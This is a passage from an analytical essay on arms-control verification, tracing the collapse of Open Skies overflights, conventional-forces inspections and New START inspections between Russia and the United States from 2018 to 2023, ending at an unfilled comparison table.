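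Georgia responded by banning Russian flights over its territory from 2012. Flights stopped for all parties in 2018. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) blames Georgia and credits a Russian gesture of goodwill for restarting the flights. The Congressional Research Service instead points to the United States' refusal in 2018 to approve Russia's switch from film to digital cameras, which needed every party's consent. The United States reversed its decision late that year, and flights resumed in 2019. The two explanations are compatible because the treaty's Consultative Commission in Vienna decided by consensus, so any member could block a decision.

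In September 2019 Russia cited flight safety in refusing to let an American and Canadian crew fly over Tsentr-2019, a large military exercise. Under the treaty, if a route crosses dangerous airspace, the host must explain the danger and then either coordinate or suspend the activity, or offer another height, route or time. It may not prohibit observation of the area altogether. Washington's case is stronger here than in the other two disputes because neighbouring countries particularly want to observe exercises, which armies have used to prepare invasions.

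Russia had begun to relax some of its restrictions on overflights by early 2020. In February it allowed the United States, Estonia and Lithuania to fly more than 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad, and the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), James Gilmore, called the flight "very cooperative". He also said Russia had promised to be less reluctant about flights over major exercises. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, thought the flight had been only "very slightly" longer and that Russia still treated its obligations as optional.

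### The American withdrawal

The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies before Russia did. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the withdrawal on 21 May 2020. His statement, quoted in *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), cited Kaliningrad, the Georgian strip, the Crimean airfield and the 2019 exercise. He also accused Russia of using its flights to choose targets for precision weapons in the United States and Europe.

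That last charge is hard to assess because the administration gave little evidence for it. Ford said he could not give details, and he conceded that such use was not "a violation per se". In 2016 Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's strategic missile programmes, had told Congress that the flights added only a little to what Russia learned by other means. Russia replied that American crews photographed more than parks and beaches. American crews had flown over Russia about three times as often as Russian crews had flown over the United States.

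American allies largely agreed with Pompeo's complaints but opposed withdrawing from the treaty. Twelve European governments said they shared the concerns about Russia but still found the treaty "functioning and useful". Germany's foreign minister said that he and his French, Polish and British colleagues had repeatedly told Pompeo that Russia's conduct did not justify leaving.

A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The administration ignored the requirement, having argued that Congress could not restrict the president in this way, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. If it had notified Congress on the day of Pompeo's announcement and then waited, the United States could not have left before 18 March 2021, by which time Joe Biden, who had condemned the withdrawal, was president.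 Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020) quotes Pompeo as saying on the day of the exit that America was more secure for it. Russia again denied any violation.

### Russia's demand and its exit

The American exit meant that Russian crews could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia, and nothing physical stopped them from giving the images to Washington. Ten days before the exit took effect, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov demanded written, legally binding promises from the remaining parties that they would not pass data on Russia to the United States or prohibit Russian flights over any part of their territory, including areas with American bases.

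The treaty already gave Russia the second of these rights. As for the first, the treaty made the pictures available to all parties and restricted their use to the treaty's purposes, but its article on the data did not expressly ban showing them to an outsider. A promise would have filled that gap on paper, but nobody could have checked whether it was kept, because any of the remaining governments could buy a copy and most of them belonged to a military alliance led by the United States.

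In Graef's account, the talks broke down quickly. On 11 December 2020 Russia submitted a draft decision to the Consultative Commission, which planned to discuss it on 25 January. On 17 December President Vladimir Putin said publicly that Russia could not let NATO members fly over it and make everything available to the Americans. On 22 December the Foreign Ministry bypassed the commission and told the other parties to accept the draft by 1 January, or Russia would begin to withdraw. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep talking. On 15 January Russia announced that it had started the withdrawal procedure. In a statement quoted in JURIST's *Russia departs from open skies treaty following US withdrawal* (2021), it blamed the United States for having "essentially destroyed the balance of interests" in the treaty.

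Russian officials said through the spring that Russia might stay in the treaty if the United States rejoined. Biden's State Department decided against rejoining, and told allies in a memo of 31 March that returning to a treaty Russia "continues to violate" would send the "wrong message". Rejoining would probably also have required a two-thirds majority in the Senate. On 27 May the United States told Russia that it would not return. The lower house of the Russian parliament had already voted to leave. Russia gave formal notice on 18 June, and its exit took effect on 18 December 2021.

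Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, attributes Russia's decision to leave both to politics and to the worry that NATO allies would pass on what they collected. Russia's offer to stay if the United States returned suggests that this worry mattered less. An American return would have increased American access, since the United States would have been entitled to all the imagery and could have sent its own crews. In exchange, Russia would have gained the right to fly over the United States. It seems to have objected more to the lack of reciprocity than to being observed.

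Coe and Vaynman's model, which focuses on what monitoring exposes, does not explain this well, because Russia had accepted that exposure for almost two decades. The Foreign Ministry counts 1,580 flights under the treaty. Russia made 646 of them, more than any other member, and received 449. A government may tolerate extensive observation as long as it gets the same in return, and may withdraw its consent when the exchange becomes one-sided, even if the observers learn no more than before.

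### What still flies

The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 remaining parties, 28 of which now belong to NATO. NATO members do not fly observation missions over each other, which leaves only Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine for them to observe. Ukraine is at war. Belarus had shared a quota and equipment with Russia, and the Russian Foreign Ministry said Belarus would leave the treaty too, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*. Belarus is still on the OSCE's list, but it had no aircraft of its own and decided not to make or receive flights in 2022.

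Bosnia has become a regular destination for observation flights. Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* (2026) reports the Bosnian defence ministry's notice of a German flight between 18 and 22 May 2026, in an Airbus A319 fitted with cameras, with Croatian, French, Czech and Hungarian representatives due to join. RTV Slon's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* (2026) announced a Turkish flight in June with British and Slovak teams. RTV Slon also announced a Romanian flight for September with teams from the Benelux countries, Spain and Portugal. In each case, Bosnian specialists were to inspect the sensors first and a Bosnian escort team was to fly with the crew.

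The overflight system still works, and crews and inspectors are keeping up their skills. But it no longer covers Russia, the country most members joined to watch. Almost a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus. The Russian Foreign Ministry estimates that the two withdrawals removed about 80 percent of the area open to observation.

### Whether satellites had made the flights redundant

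Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, defended the American exit from the Open Skies Treaty by saying that the treaty relied on "wet film and antiquated aircraft" and that anyone could now download commercial pictures in seconds. Commercial satellite pictures are indeed slightly sharper, with a resolution of 25 centimetres against the treaty's limit of 30, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Critics replied that the administration was contradicting itself, because if satellites could replace the flights so easily, Russia could hardly be learning anything dangerous from flying over American infrastructure.

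How often aircraft and satellites can observe a site matters more than a five-centimetre difference in resolution. Russia received 449 observation flights in the 18 years before the pandemic grounded them in March 2020, or about 25 a year over the largest country in the world. Commercial satellites can return to the same place every day, and they need no permission or notice.

Aircraft could photograph beneath cloud and were cheaper than satellites, as the OSCE's *Open Skies* (2012) points out. It also says that better satellites were making the flights less and less viable, and commercial radar satellites, which see through cloud, have since weakened the first advantage. Aircraft could also follow long, winding objects. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that crews had photographed Russian railway lines that a satellite could not easily capture in one pass, which helped analysts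 understand how Russia might move nuclear warheads. The official also said that the flights had helped to preview sites for New START inspections.

The loss of Open Skies flights was greater for smaller countries. The Baltic states had no observation aircraft of their own, but they could join another country's mission and own the pictures. The US government said it was looking at ways to share more of its own imagery. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, warned that preparing secret pictures for release takes time, and that commercial ones would face accusations of being "unofficial, doctored, biased". Open Skies pictures were harder to dismiss because Russian monitors were on board when the crew took them and Russia had its own copies.

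In the winter of 2021 to 2022, just after Russia left the Open Skies Treaty, commercial satellites photographed Russian troops and equipment massing near Ukraine, and newspapers published the pictures. Russia said that the troops were exercising and that it had no plan to invade, so it did not need to call the pictures fake. Pictures taken from an aircraft with Russian officers on board would have shown the same troops, and Russia would have given the same explanation.

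By 2020, the United States had little need for the overflights to find Russian forces, apart from some special uses. But the flights still provided evidence that both sides had agreed in advance to accept, and pictures for governments without satellites. They also brought officers from the two countries into regular contact, which satellites could not do. This gave each country some practice in hosting the other's military, though its value is hard to judge because nobody measured it.

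### Counting tanks and troops on the ground

When Russia stopped allowing Open Skies flights over its territory, it had already been refusing inspectors under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe for 14 years. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed that treaty in November 1990. It capped the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals, with a limit of 20,000 tanks a side. The parties exchanged figures every year and let inspectors visit declared bases at short notice to count the equipment. They had failed to add inspections from the air, and Open Skies was partly meant to help fill that gap.

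The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set limits for two blocs, NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Those limits stopped making sense after the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its members later joined NATO. In 1999 the parties signed a revised version with limits for each country. NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia removed its remaining troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia ratified it and said that the troops had nothing to do with the treaty. On 12 December 2007 Russia suspended the original treaty, citing the unratified revision and NATO's expansion, and stopped providing data and receiving inspectors. The treaty had a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension. In 2023 Russia also suspended New START without withdrawing from it.

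NATO countries kept offering Russia data and inspections for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States stopped, and its allies followed. The failure of these offers is evidence against the idea that one side can restore inspections by setting an example. Russia was receiving the other side's information without sharing its own, so it had little reason to resume sharing.

Russia formally withdrew from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 7 November 2023, blaming NATO's enlargement, including Finland's entry that April. NATO condemned the decision, and its members that belonged to the treaty announced the same day that they would suspend it. The remaining members thereby lost a working system of limits and visits among themselves. Inspections in Russia had already stopped in 2007.

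The Vienna Document lasted longer, perhaps because it required less. It is a political commitment among the OSCE's participating states, last revised in 2011, and does not limit weapons. Each state reports yearly on its forces, gives warning of large exercises and accepts up to three inspections a year, in which other states check a chosen area for military activity. Other states' officers may also visit individual units to compare them with the reported data.

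These visits continued in Russia until shortly before the invasion of Ukraine. The Barents Observer's *Russia leaves Open Skies Treaty, but on-ground arms inspections continue* (2021) shows a Norwegian officer examining weapons of the 200th Separate Motor Rifle Brigade at Pechenga, near the Norwegian border, on 7 December 2021. He was probably there under the Vienna Document, since Russia had long before stopped admitting inspectors under the conventional forces treaty. Russia invaded Ukraine eleven weeks later, and the 200th Brigade was among the units it sent. Inspectors can check a brigade's weapons but not how its government intends to use them.

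The Vienna Document let a worried state demand an explanation of unusual military activity. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022, but Russia did not provide the explanation. Russia has never formally renounced the document, but since the invasion it has stopped supplying the yearly data, and Western inspectors no longer visit its forces. Russian officials have said they see no point in military openness towards countries arming Ukraine.

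## From pandemic pause to closed sites, 2020 to 2022

Vienna Document visits to Russian forces ended because of the war in Ukraine, but New START inspections stopped almost two years before the invasion. Russia and the United States agreed to halt them in late March 2020 because Covid-19 was spreading, and at first neither government blamed the other. The treaty year had begun on 5 February, and each side had already made two of its 18 inspections, according to *New START data as of 1 March* (2020).

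Both governments expected a short break. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *Decision on halting inspections under New START made upon mutual agreement* that the halt was to last until 1 May. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister who spoke for his government on arms control, said that the two sides had put the agreement in writing and that he expected visits to resume once the coronavirus situation returned to normal. The two sides also postponed a March meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission until the autumn.

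A break of a few weeks would have done little harm, because a government that used it to load extra warheads would have had to remove them before the inspectors returned, without knowing when that would be. That deterrent weakened as the break went on. Each side left 16 inspections unused in that treaty year and all 18 in the next. If one missile in 20 had carried undeclared warheads throughout, random Type One inspections over those two years would have had roughly a 60 percent chance of finding one.

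New START nearly expired during the pause. Its original term ran until 5 February 2021, and the two governments completed a five-year extension, the longest the treaty allowed, two days before the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*. The Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, had argued in January that the United States needed to keep the treaty's "intrusive inspection and notification tools". Notifications were still arriving, but no American had inspected a Russian base for ten months. The extension preserved the right to inspect but did not restart inspections.

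Russia had been pressing for an extension since at least March 2020, so this was probably the United States' best chance to bargain for a date to restart inspections. But with the pandemic near its worst, it is hard to see how either government could have kept to one.

Talks about restarting the visits began in mid-2021, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes arms control. By then the gap in visits was longer than the one that had worried General Chilton before New START took effect. The Bilateral Consultative Commission met in October 2021. In December Ryabkov still said that visits would resume "as the sanitary situation improves", according to the association.

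After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off its regular strategic stability talks with Russia, last held in January. The United States and its allies also closed their airspace to Russian planes. The US and Russian governments kept talking about inspections.

### The notice of August 2022

In early August 2022 the United States notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection, which the treaty allowed with as little as 32 hours' notice before the team landed. *New START* (2022), from the German broadcaster DW, reports that the visit was due within days. JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* quotes Ryabkov as saying that the notice had "worked as the trigger" for what Russia did next and that it looked like "an outright provocation".

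On 8 August Russia told the United States that it was temporarily exempting from inspection every Russian site that American inspectors could visit under New START, as well as those where Russia might hold exhibitions of new or converted weapons. In *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry said the United States was trying to restart inspections on terms "creating unilateral advantages for the United States". The ministry promised to cancel the exemption immediately once the two sides had solved the problems, and said that Russia remained "fully committed" to the treaty's provisions.

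Russia wanted the two governments to agree on terms before anyone travelled, but its objection is easy to misread as a complaint about lack of notice. Shannon Bugos, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, reported in *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (2022) that the ministry had accused the United States of attempting an inspection without prior notice. The ministry's own English text has "without prior arrangement", and Interfax's *Russia making sites subject to inspections under New START temporarily unavailable* (2022) translates the Russian as an attempt to restart inspections "as a fait accompli". Ryabkov complained about receiving the notice.

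Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute, read it that way too. In DFNC's *Temporary Measures*, he suggested that Russia would have preferred to settle the restart formally, for instance through a Bilateral Consultative Commission decision that took account of the new circumstances.

Whether Russia was entitled to this depends on the written agreement of March 2020. New START did not require the host's consent to each inspection. But the two governments had halted the visits together, and Ryabkov's account of that agreement does not make clear who would decide when conditions were normal again. If either side could decide, the United States had the right to send a notice. If both had to agree, Russia had a reasonable procedural complaint, although that would not by itself have justified closing every site.

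### Russia's grounds and the American answers

The Foreign Ministry's first complaint was that regular flights between the two countries had stopped and that American allies and partners had closed their airspace to the Russian planes that carried inspectors. The ministry said it had asked those countries about the closures and received no answer.

American officials replied that Russian inspection planes had "viable air routes" to the United States and that inspectors could also take commercial flights, according to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023). The treaty did allow commercial flights. Its annex on inspections also required each country to issue standing clearance for the other's inspection planes and to approve their flight plans in time. The United States had evidently issued that clearance at some point, because the U.S. State Department (2023) announced in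 June 2023 that it was revoking it.

The United States could open only its own airspace to Russian inspectors, but a plane can cross the north Pacific from the Russian Far East to the United States without entering a third country's airspace. Other countries' closures therefore did not make the journey impossible, though they probably made it longer and more expensive.

The ministry also complained that countries along the possible routes had tightened their visa rules for Russian inspectors and aircrews, while Americans travelling to Russia had no such trouble. American officials said that Russian inspectors had "the necessary visas". At least some did hold American visas, since the State Department revoked them in June 2023. But an American visa does not necessarily allow a Russian inspector to change planes, or a Russian crew to refuel, in another country, so the American reply addressed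 only part of the complaint. The visa complaint was probably Russia's most reasonable practical point.

Payments are harder to assess, because the ministry did not name them and referred only to "other issues known to the US", which the two sides were discussing privately. Sanctions on Russian banks may have been among these issues, since a visiting crew has to pay for fuel and airport services. Bugos reported in *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (2022) that Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, said on 16 August that American sanctions were "fully compatible" with New START and did not prevent Russian inspectors from working in the United States. His statement was broad enough to cover payments, but outsiders cannot tell whether he was right about them without knowing what Russia had raised.

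The ministry also said that the United States was recording more than 120,000 new Covid-19 cases and 300 to 400 deaths a day, and described the health of inspectors and aircrews on both sides as its main priority. The United States had spent about a year discussing with Russia how to restart the visits safely, and in August it was ready to send its own inspectors.

The ministry cited a rate at which about one American in 2,800 was testing positive each day. At that rate, a group of ten Russians spending a week in the country would have had a 2 or 3 percent chance of an infection among them. The real risk was several times higher because many people never reported their infections, but tests and masks could have reduced it. The pandemic was a good enough reason to pause inspections in March 2020, when both governments thought so, but by August 2022 it was the weakest of Russia's grounds.

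Drawing on these points, the ministry argued that access was unequal because Americans could reach Russian bases while the United States was in effect "depriving the Russian Federation of the right to conduct inspections on American territory". Washington's first replies did little to answer this charge. The State Department said it kept discussions about carrying out the treaty confidential and, according to The Moscow Times (2022), referred in general terms to reciprocity. A spokesperson for the National Security Council, which advises the president, called the inspections "mutually beneficial" and said they had to continue "even where geopolitical tensions are high".

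Russia could have tested its charge of unequal treatment by giving notice of an inspection in the United States. If its inspectors had then been unable to get there, Russia would have had strong evidence for the charge, while their arrival would have refuted most of the Foreign Ministry's argument.

Russia publicly complained about reciprocity, as it had over Open Skies. The ministry's statement did not mention what American inspectors might learn at a Russian base. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a government at war would worry about this, especially when the inspectors' government was helping its enemy, and Russia may well have worried about it privately.

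### Whether the exemption clause could cover every site

Russia relied on paragraph 5 of Section I in Part Five of the treaty's protocol, which lets the host temporarily exempt "appropriate facilities" from inspection "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". The host must notify the other side through diplomatic channels and explain its reason.

Russia followed the procedure, and a literal reading of the paragraph gives its position some support. The paragraph does not limit how many sites can be exempted or for how long. It also does not require the other side's consent or let an outside body reject the explanation.

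The history of the paragraph supports the opposite reading. *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, explains that the negotiators wanted the exemption for sites where inspectors would get in the way of an urgent operation that was important to the owner's security but unrelated to relations between Russia and the United States. It gives two examples, an air base supporting a military operation and a site badly damaged in a natural disaster. It also says the parties agreed that exemptions should be "infrequent". This is one side's account of a shared understanding, but the Americans wrote it long before the dispute, when they had their own bases to protect and no obvious reason to describe the exemption as narrower than it was.

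Russia's reasons do not fit that purpose. A fire at a missile base would be a reason to keep inspectors away from that base, but Russia cited the closure of European airspace to its planes and the number of infections in the United States, neither of which has to do with the condition of any site in Russia. The State Department made a similar objection in January 2023, when it reported that Russia had "not cited any specific conditions at any specific facilities".

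Russia could have claimed an exemption only for its heavy bomber airfields. The bombers were firing cruise missiles at Ukraine in 2022, so the airfields were supporting a military operation, much as in the American example. The United States might have answered that the war did affect its relations with Russia, because it was arming Ukraine. Russia would still have had an arguable case, and the exemption would have left its missile silos and submarine bases open to inspection.

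Calling the exemption temporary did not help much either. Russia tied its end to changes in airspace and visa rules that other countries had tightened because of the invasion, and they were unlikely to relax them while the war went on. Exempting every site for an unknown period cancels the right to inspect, which is very hard to call "not inconsistent with" a treaty whose warhead limit depended on inspectors. Russia misused the exemption paragraph, but the drafters had made this easier by leaving out a time limit and a cap on the number of exempt sites. Either would have forced Russia to refuse inspections in a more openly unlawful way.

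Refusing inspections had few immediate consequences for Russia. Russia and the United States kept exchanging data and had sent each other 24,296 notifications since the treaty began, Bugos reported in September. In April, Russia had notified the United States before testing the Sarmat, its new heavy missile. Stefanovich pointed out that both countries had managed without inspections since the spring of 2020 and seemed fairly satisfied with notifications and satellites.

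He also listed what each side still wanted to see. The Americans wanted to inspect the Sarmat, and to inspect again the Avangard, a manoeuvring warhead that a missile carries into space. The Russians wanted to settle the long-running dispute over converted Trident launchers, and would eventually want to examine the new American bomber, submarine and land-based missile. Those American weapons were still years from service, which may have made it easier for Russia to wait.

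### The American intelligence assessment

Four days after the exemption, the National Intelligence Council gave its explanation in *Nuclear Arms Control Takes Back Seat to the War in Ukraine* (2022). The council, which writes assessments for the American intelligence agencies as a group, judged that Russia had probably halted the inspections out of frustration with American military and intelligence support for Ukraine. It thought Russian leaders might see the refusal as a useful way to express that frustration.

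The analysts thought the practical complaints were mainly a way to stall. Russia probably believed that by citing Covid-19 and flight restrictions it could delay inspections until it had achieved its aims in Ukraine, and meanwhile blame the United States for ignoring its concerns. But the analysts did not dismiss the complaints entirely. The probable causes they listed included Russia's doubts about whether it could manage the logistics of inspections under sanctions and restrictions on its aircraft, and its suspicion that the United States was using the restart to make it look uncooperative. That suspicion would explain why Ryabkov called an ordinary treaty notice a provocation.

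The council did not think Russia wanted to abandon New START. It judged that Russia still valued arms control as a way to constrain American nuclear forces, and that the treaty helped Russia keep strategic parity with the United States. Russia was probably keeping its options open until it saw how the war went, and could let inspectors back in when it thought conditions had improved. The council also considered Russia's long-standing complaints about how the United States carried out the treaty, but judged that none was serious enough for Russia to have stopped inspections to win American concessions on it.

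The memorandum is one government's estimate of its rival's motives in a dispute between them. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, declassified part of it in September 2024, so readers see the conclusions without much of the evidence. Nearly every judgment includes the word "probably." But the analysts wrote it in secret for their own officials, who needed to know what Russia would do next, and they credited Russia with more interest in the treaty than propagandists would have.

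Later events fit the memorandum fairly well. Russia suspended the treaty six months later but never withdrew from it, which is consistent with wanting to keep its options open. Russia did not let inspectors back in, but the analysts had said their return would depend on the war.

They had also described a government that wanted limits on American weapons more than it wanted inspections. After the 2021 extension, Russia could keep American inspectors out and both countries' limits would still hold until February 2026, unless the United States gave up the limits in response. That was unlikely, because the United States valued the limits too.

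### Inspections before a new treaty

The United States tried to give Russia a reason to allow inspections by linking them to the next treaty. On 1 August, a week before the exemption, President Biden told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that he was ready to negotiate a replacement for New START quickly if he had "a willing partner operating in good faith". The conference's final draft, written after Russia had closed its sites, would have committed both countries to carrying out New START in full and seeking a successor before 2026. Russia accepted that language, according to the Arms Control Association, but it blocked the document because of what it said about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russian troops had occupied.

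On 31 August Vladimir Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said there were "signals" that talks might start soon. The next day a spokesperson for the National Security Council set a condition, saying the "first step is to resume inspections" under the existing treaty.

The United States would discuss a successor treaty only after Russia had readmitted inspectors. This demand made sense, since any new treaty would probably need inspections too, and senators asked to approve it would want to know why Russia was refusing the ones it had already accepted. But the demand gave the United States little leverage. It had broken off the strategic stability dialogue in February, so there were no talks to withhold, and the existing limits would not expire for more than three years. Russia had also said that it would readmit inspectors only after the two sides had dealt with its complaints.

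The two governments could make progress through the Bilateral Consultative Commission, because the American condition did not apply to it. They agreed to hold a session in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December 2022, the commission's first in more than a year. The return of inspectors was to be one of the main topics.

### The cancelled meeting in Cairo

Russia called off the session on 28 November, the day before it was due to open. American diplomats said Russia had "unilaterally postponed" the meeting and had promised to propose new dates, according to Meduza's *At last minute, Moscow postpones planned consultations with Washington on strategic arms* (2022). The Russian Foreign Ministry confirmed the postponement without explaining it.

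Ryabkov gave several reasons the following day. He said the Americans wanted to discuss only the resumption of inspections and refused to take up Russia's questions about how the two sides counted weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Russia says nuclear talks with U.S. delayed amid differences, tension over Ukraine* (2022). The Washington Times (2022) quotes him as saying the two sides had not fully agreed on the programme, which he called perhaps a "technicality" but a politically meaningful one. He also said that events in Ukraine had affected the decision and that Russia had made it "at the political level".

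The State Department replied that it was ready to meet as soon as possible and that resuming inspections was a priority for keeping the treaty useful.

Ryabkov's complaint about the agenda may have been accurate, since the United States had been saying for months that inspections came first, but it is not a convincing reason to cancel. The parties had created the commission to handle disputes such as the one over converted launchers, and the session would have lasted eight days. Russia could have raised its concerns in Cairo and, if the Americans had refused to discuss them, walked out and said why.

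The political explanation is more plausible, and Russian officials soon relied on it more openly. In early December Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov explained the cancellation at least partly by saying that it was impossible to discuss strategic stability "while ignoring everything that is happening in Ukraine". In August his ministry had cited flight routes, visas and infections, but not the war itself. Lavrov's explanation was close to the one American analysts had given their own government four days after the exemption.

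Andrey Baklitskiy, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, told Meduza that the cancellation did not put New START "in immediate danger". Ryabkov at first insisted that Russia had only postponed the session, as Bugos reported in *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (2022). He later said, "It's just been canceled." The protocol required the commission to meet within 45 days of the date a party had requested. Counted from 29 November, that period ended on 13 January 2023, and Russia had not agreed to a new date.

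## Suspension, expiry and limits without inspectors, 2023 to 2026

The deadline for rescheduling the Cairo session passed on 13 January 2023, and on 31 January the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START. It found that Russia had refused inspections by citing an exemption that did not apply, and had failed to convene the Bilateral Consultative Commission in time. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account from the American Society of International Law, the department said that nothing in the treaty excused a party from a meeting for the reasons Russia had given.

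The department did not accuse Russia of having too many weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the department thought Russia had probably been under the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant. In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the cap, on 540 deployed missiles and bombers.

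A State Department spokesperson said on 1 February that Russia could return to compliance by readmitting inspectors and attending a session of the commission. A week later, in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), the Russian Foreign Ministry "categorically" rejected the US finding of non-compliance. It accused the United States of waging a "total hybrid war" on Russia but reaffirmed Russia's "unwavering commitment" to New START. Thirteen days later, President Putin suspended the treaty.

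### Russia's reasons for the suspension

Putin announced the suspension in his annual address to parliament on 21 February 2023. He said Russia was "not exiting the treaty completely", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin* (2023). He complained that the West wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and was at the same time "going into our nuclear facilities", as translated in Atalayar's *Russia renounces nuclear disarmament and prepares for long military campaign*. Parliament approved the suspension the next day, and Russia formally notified the United States on 28 February.

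The Russian Foreign Ministry explained the reasons in more detail on the day of the speech. Its broadest reason was the war in Ukraine. New START's preamble committed both countries to mutual trust and to "indivisible security", the idea that no state should make itself safer at another's expense. The ministry argued that the United States had abandoned those principles by trying to defeat Russia, and that arms control was "inseparable from the geopolitical, military and strategic reality".

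The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, took the opposite view, saying the United States would discuss limits on long-range weapons "irrespective of anything else going on in the world". Moscow and Washington had mostly worked that way during the Cold War, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, although the Senate refused to ratify one treaty, SALT II, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The disagreement mattered for inspections because, if Russia would readmit inspectors only once overall relations had improved, the United States could not get them back by solving the problems with flights and visas.

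The ministry's most specific complaint was about attacks on sites covered by the treaty. Russia had reported Ukrainian drone strikes on two bomber bases, Engels and Dyagilevo, in December 2022. The ministry said that Ukraine had organised such attacks with American technical and intelligence help, but gave no evidence of this help. It called the American demand for immediate access to the same sites "utterly cynical".

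The ministry was now describing something close to Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff between transparency and security, though in August 2022 it had not mentioned what inspectors might learn. Inspectors at a bomber base might notice which aircraft were damaged, how crews had dispersed the rest and what was protecting them. Satellites could already photograph much of this, because bombers park in the open, but a country at war has good reason to withhold whatever satellites miss. Data exchanges and notifications carried a similar risk, because Russia used them to tell the United States where each bomber was based.

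But the risk to bombers explains only part of what Russia did. The United States had asked for an inspection four months before the December strikes, and Russia had refused. Russia also kept inspectors away from missile silos and submarine bases, which Ukraine was not attacking. It even refused to attend meetings of a commission that met in third countries and did not carry out inspections.

Putin also demanded that any future arrangement take account of British and French nuclear weapons. The ministry argued that Britain and France had shown their involvement by joining a NATO statement that supported the American position on New START. Their weapons are a weak reason for suspending the treaty, because both countries were nuclear-armed NATO members when Russia signed it in 2010. Taking account of them is a more reasonable condition for a new treaty, since Russia faces three allied nuclear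 powers and the United States also wants to include a third country, China.

The ministry also complained that the United States had kept developing missile defences, although the treaty's preamble recognised a link between defensive and offensive weapons. The preamble did recognise that link, but Liang and Kimball point out that it also declared that the defences existing at the time did not undermine either side's offensive forces.

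Finally, the ministry accused the United States of breaking the numerical limits. It said Washington had removed more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count by renaming them or by converting them in ways Russia could not reliably verify. Most of these were the Trident launch tubes and B-52H bombers that the two countries had long disputed. The charge was serious because on 1 March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed, so another 100 would have put it an eighth over the limit. Yet Russia had known about these conversions when it agreed to extend the treaty in 2021.

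### Whether Russia could suspend the treaty

New START let either party withdraw but did not mention suspension. Western experts cited by VOA, the American government broadcaster, objected to Russia's suspension on this ground, and in March 2023 the State Department declared the suspension "legally invalid".

New START has no suspension clause, but general treaty law can still allow a party to suspend it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one party to a bilateral treaty may suspend it if the other commits a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. The Russian Foreign Ministry used almost the same language as the convention when it accused the United States of a "material breach".

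Russia's legal case for suspension depended on whether the United States had broken the treaty. U.S. support for Ukraine did not violate any limit on missiles or bombers. Wrongly excluding a hundred launchers and bombers from the count would have been a material breach, but the treaty gave neither side a veto over the other's conversion methods, and the United States said it had followed the required procedures.

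The ministry also claimed a "fundamental change of circumstances", a separate ground in the Vienna Convention that courts apply very narrowly. A state cannot use it if the change results from its own breach of an obligation owed to the other party, and most governments regard the invasion of Ukraine as a breach of the United Nations Charter. The convention also requires a state to announce its intention to suspend and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months for objections, but Russia stopped sending notifications on the day it gave notice.

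The American legal position looks stronger, but the United States could not enforce it. When the United States proposed an emergency session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission in March 2023, Russia refused, citing the suspension.

### The American response

The United States called Russia's suspension of New START invalid, and so accepted that the treaty still bound both countries. A valid suspension would have freed the United States to stop carrying out the treaty too. Washington relied instead on countermeasures, in which a state withholds something it owes another state to push that state back into compliance. International law allows countermeasures if they are proportionate and reversible.

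The United States took its countermeasures in two steps, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). On 30 March it withheld its half-yearly data after confirming that Russia would not send its own. On 1 June it stopped sending treaty notifications, closed its sites to Russian inspectors and said it would not share telemetry. It told Russia about each measure in advance and offered to reverse them all if Russia returned to compliance.

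On 15 May, the United States published its totals for 1 March: 662 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,419 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers. These totals were a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia. The full database also listed facilities and individual missiles, details Russia would have needed to check the totals.

| Activity | What Russia did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
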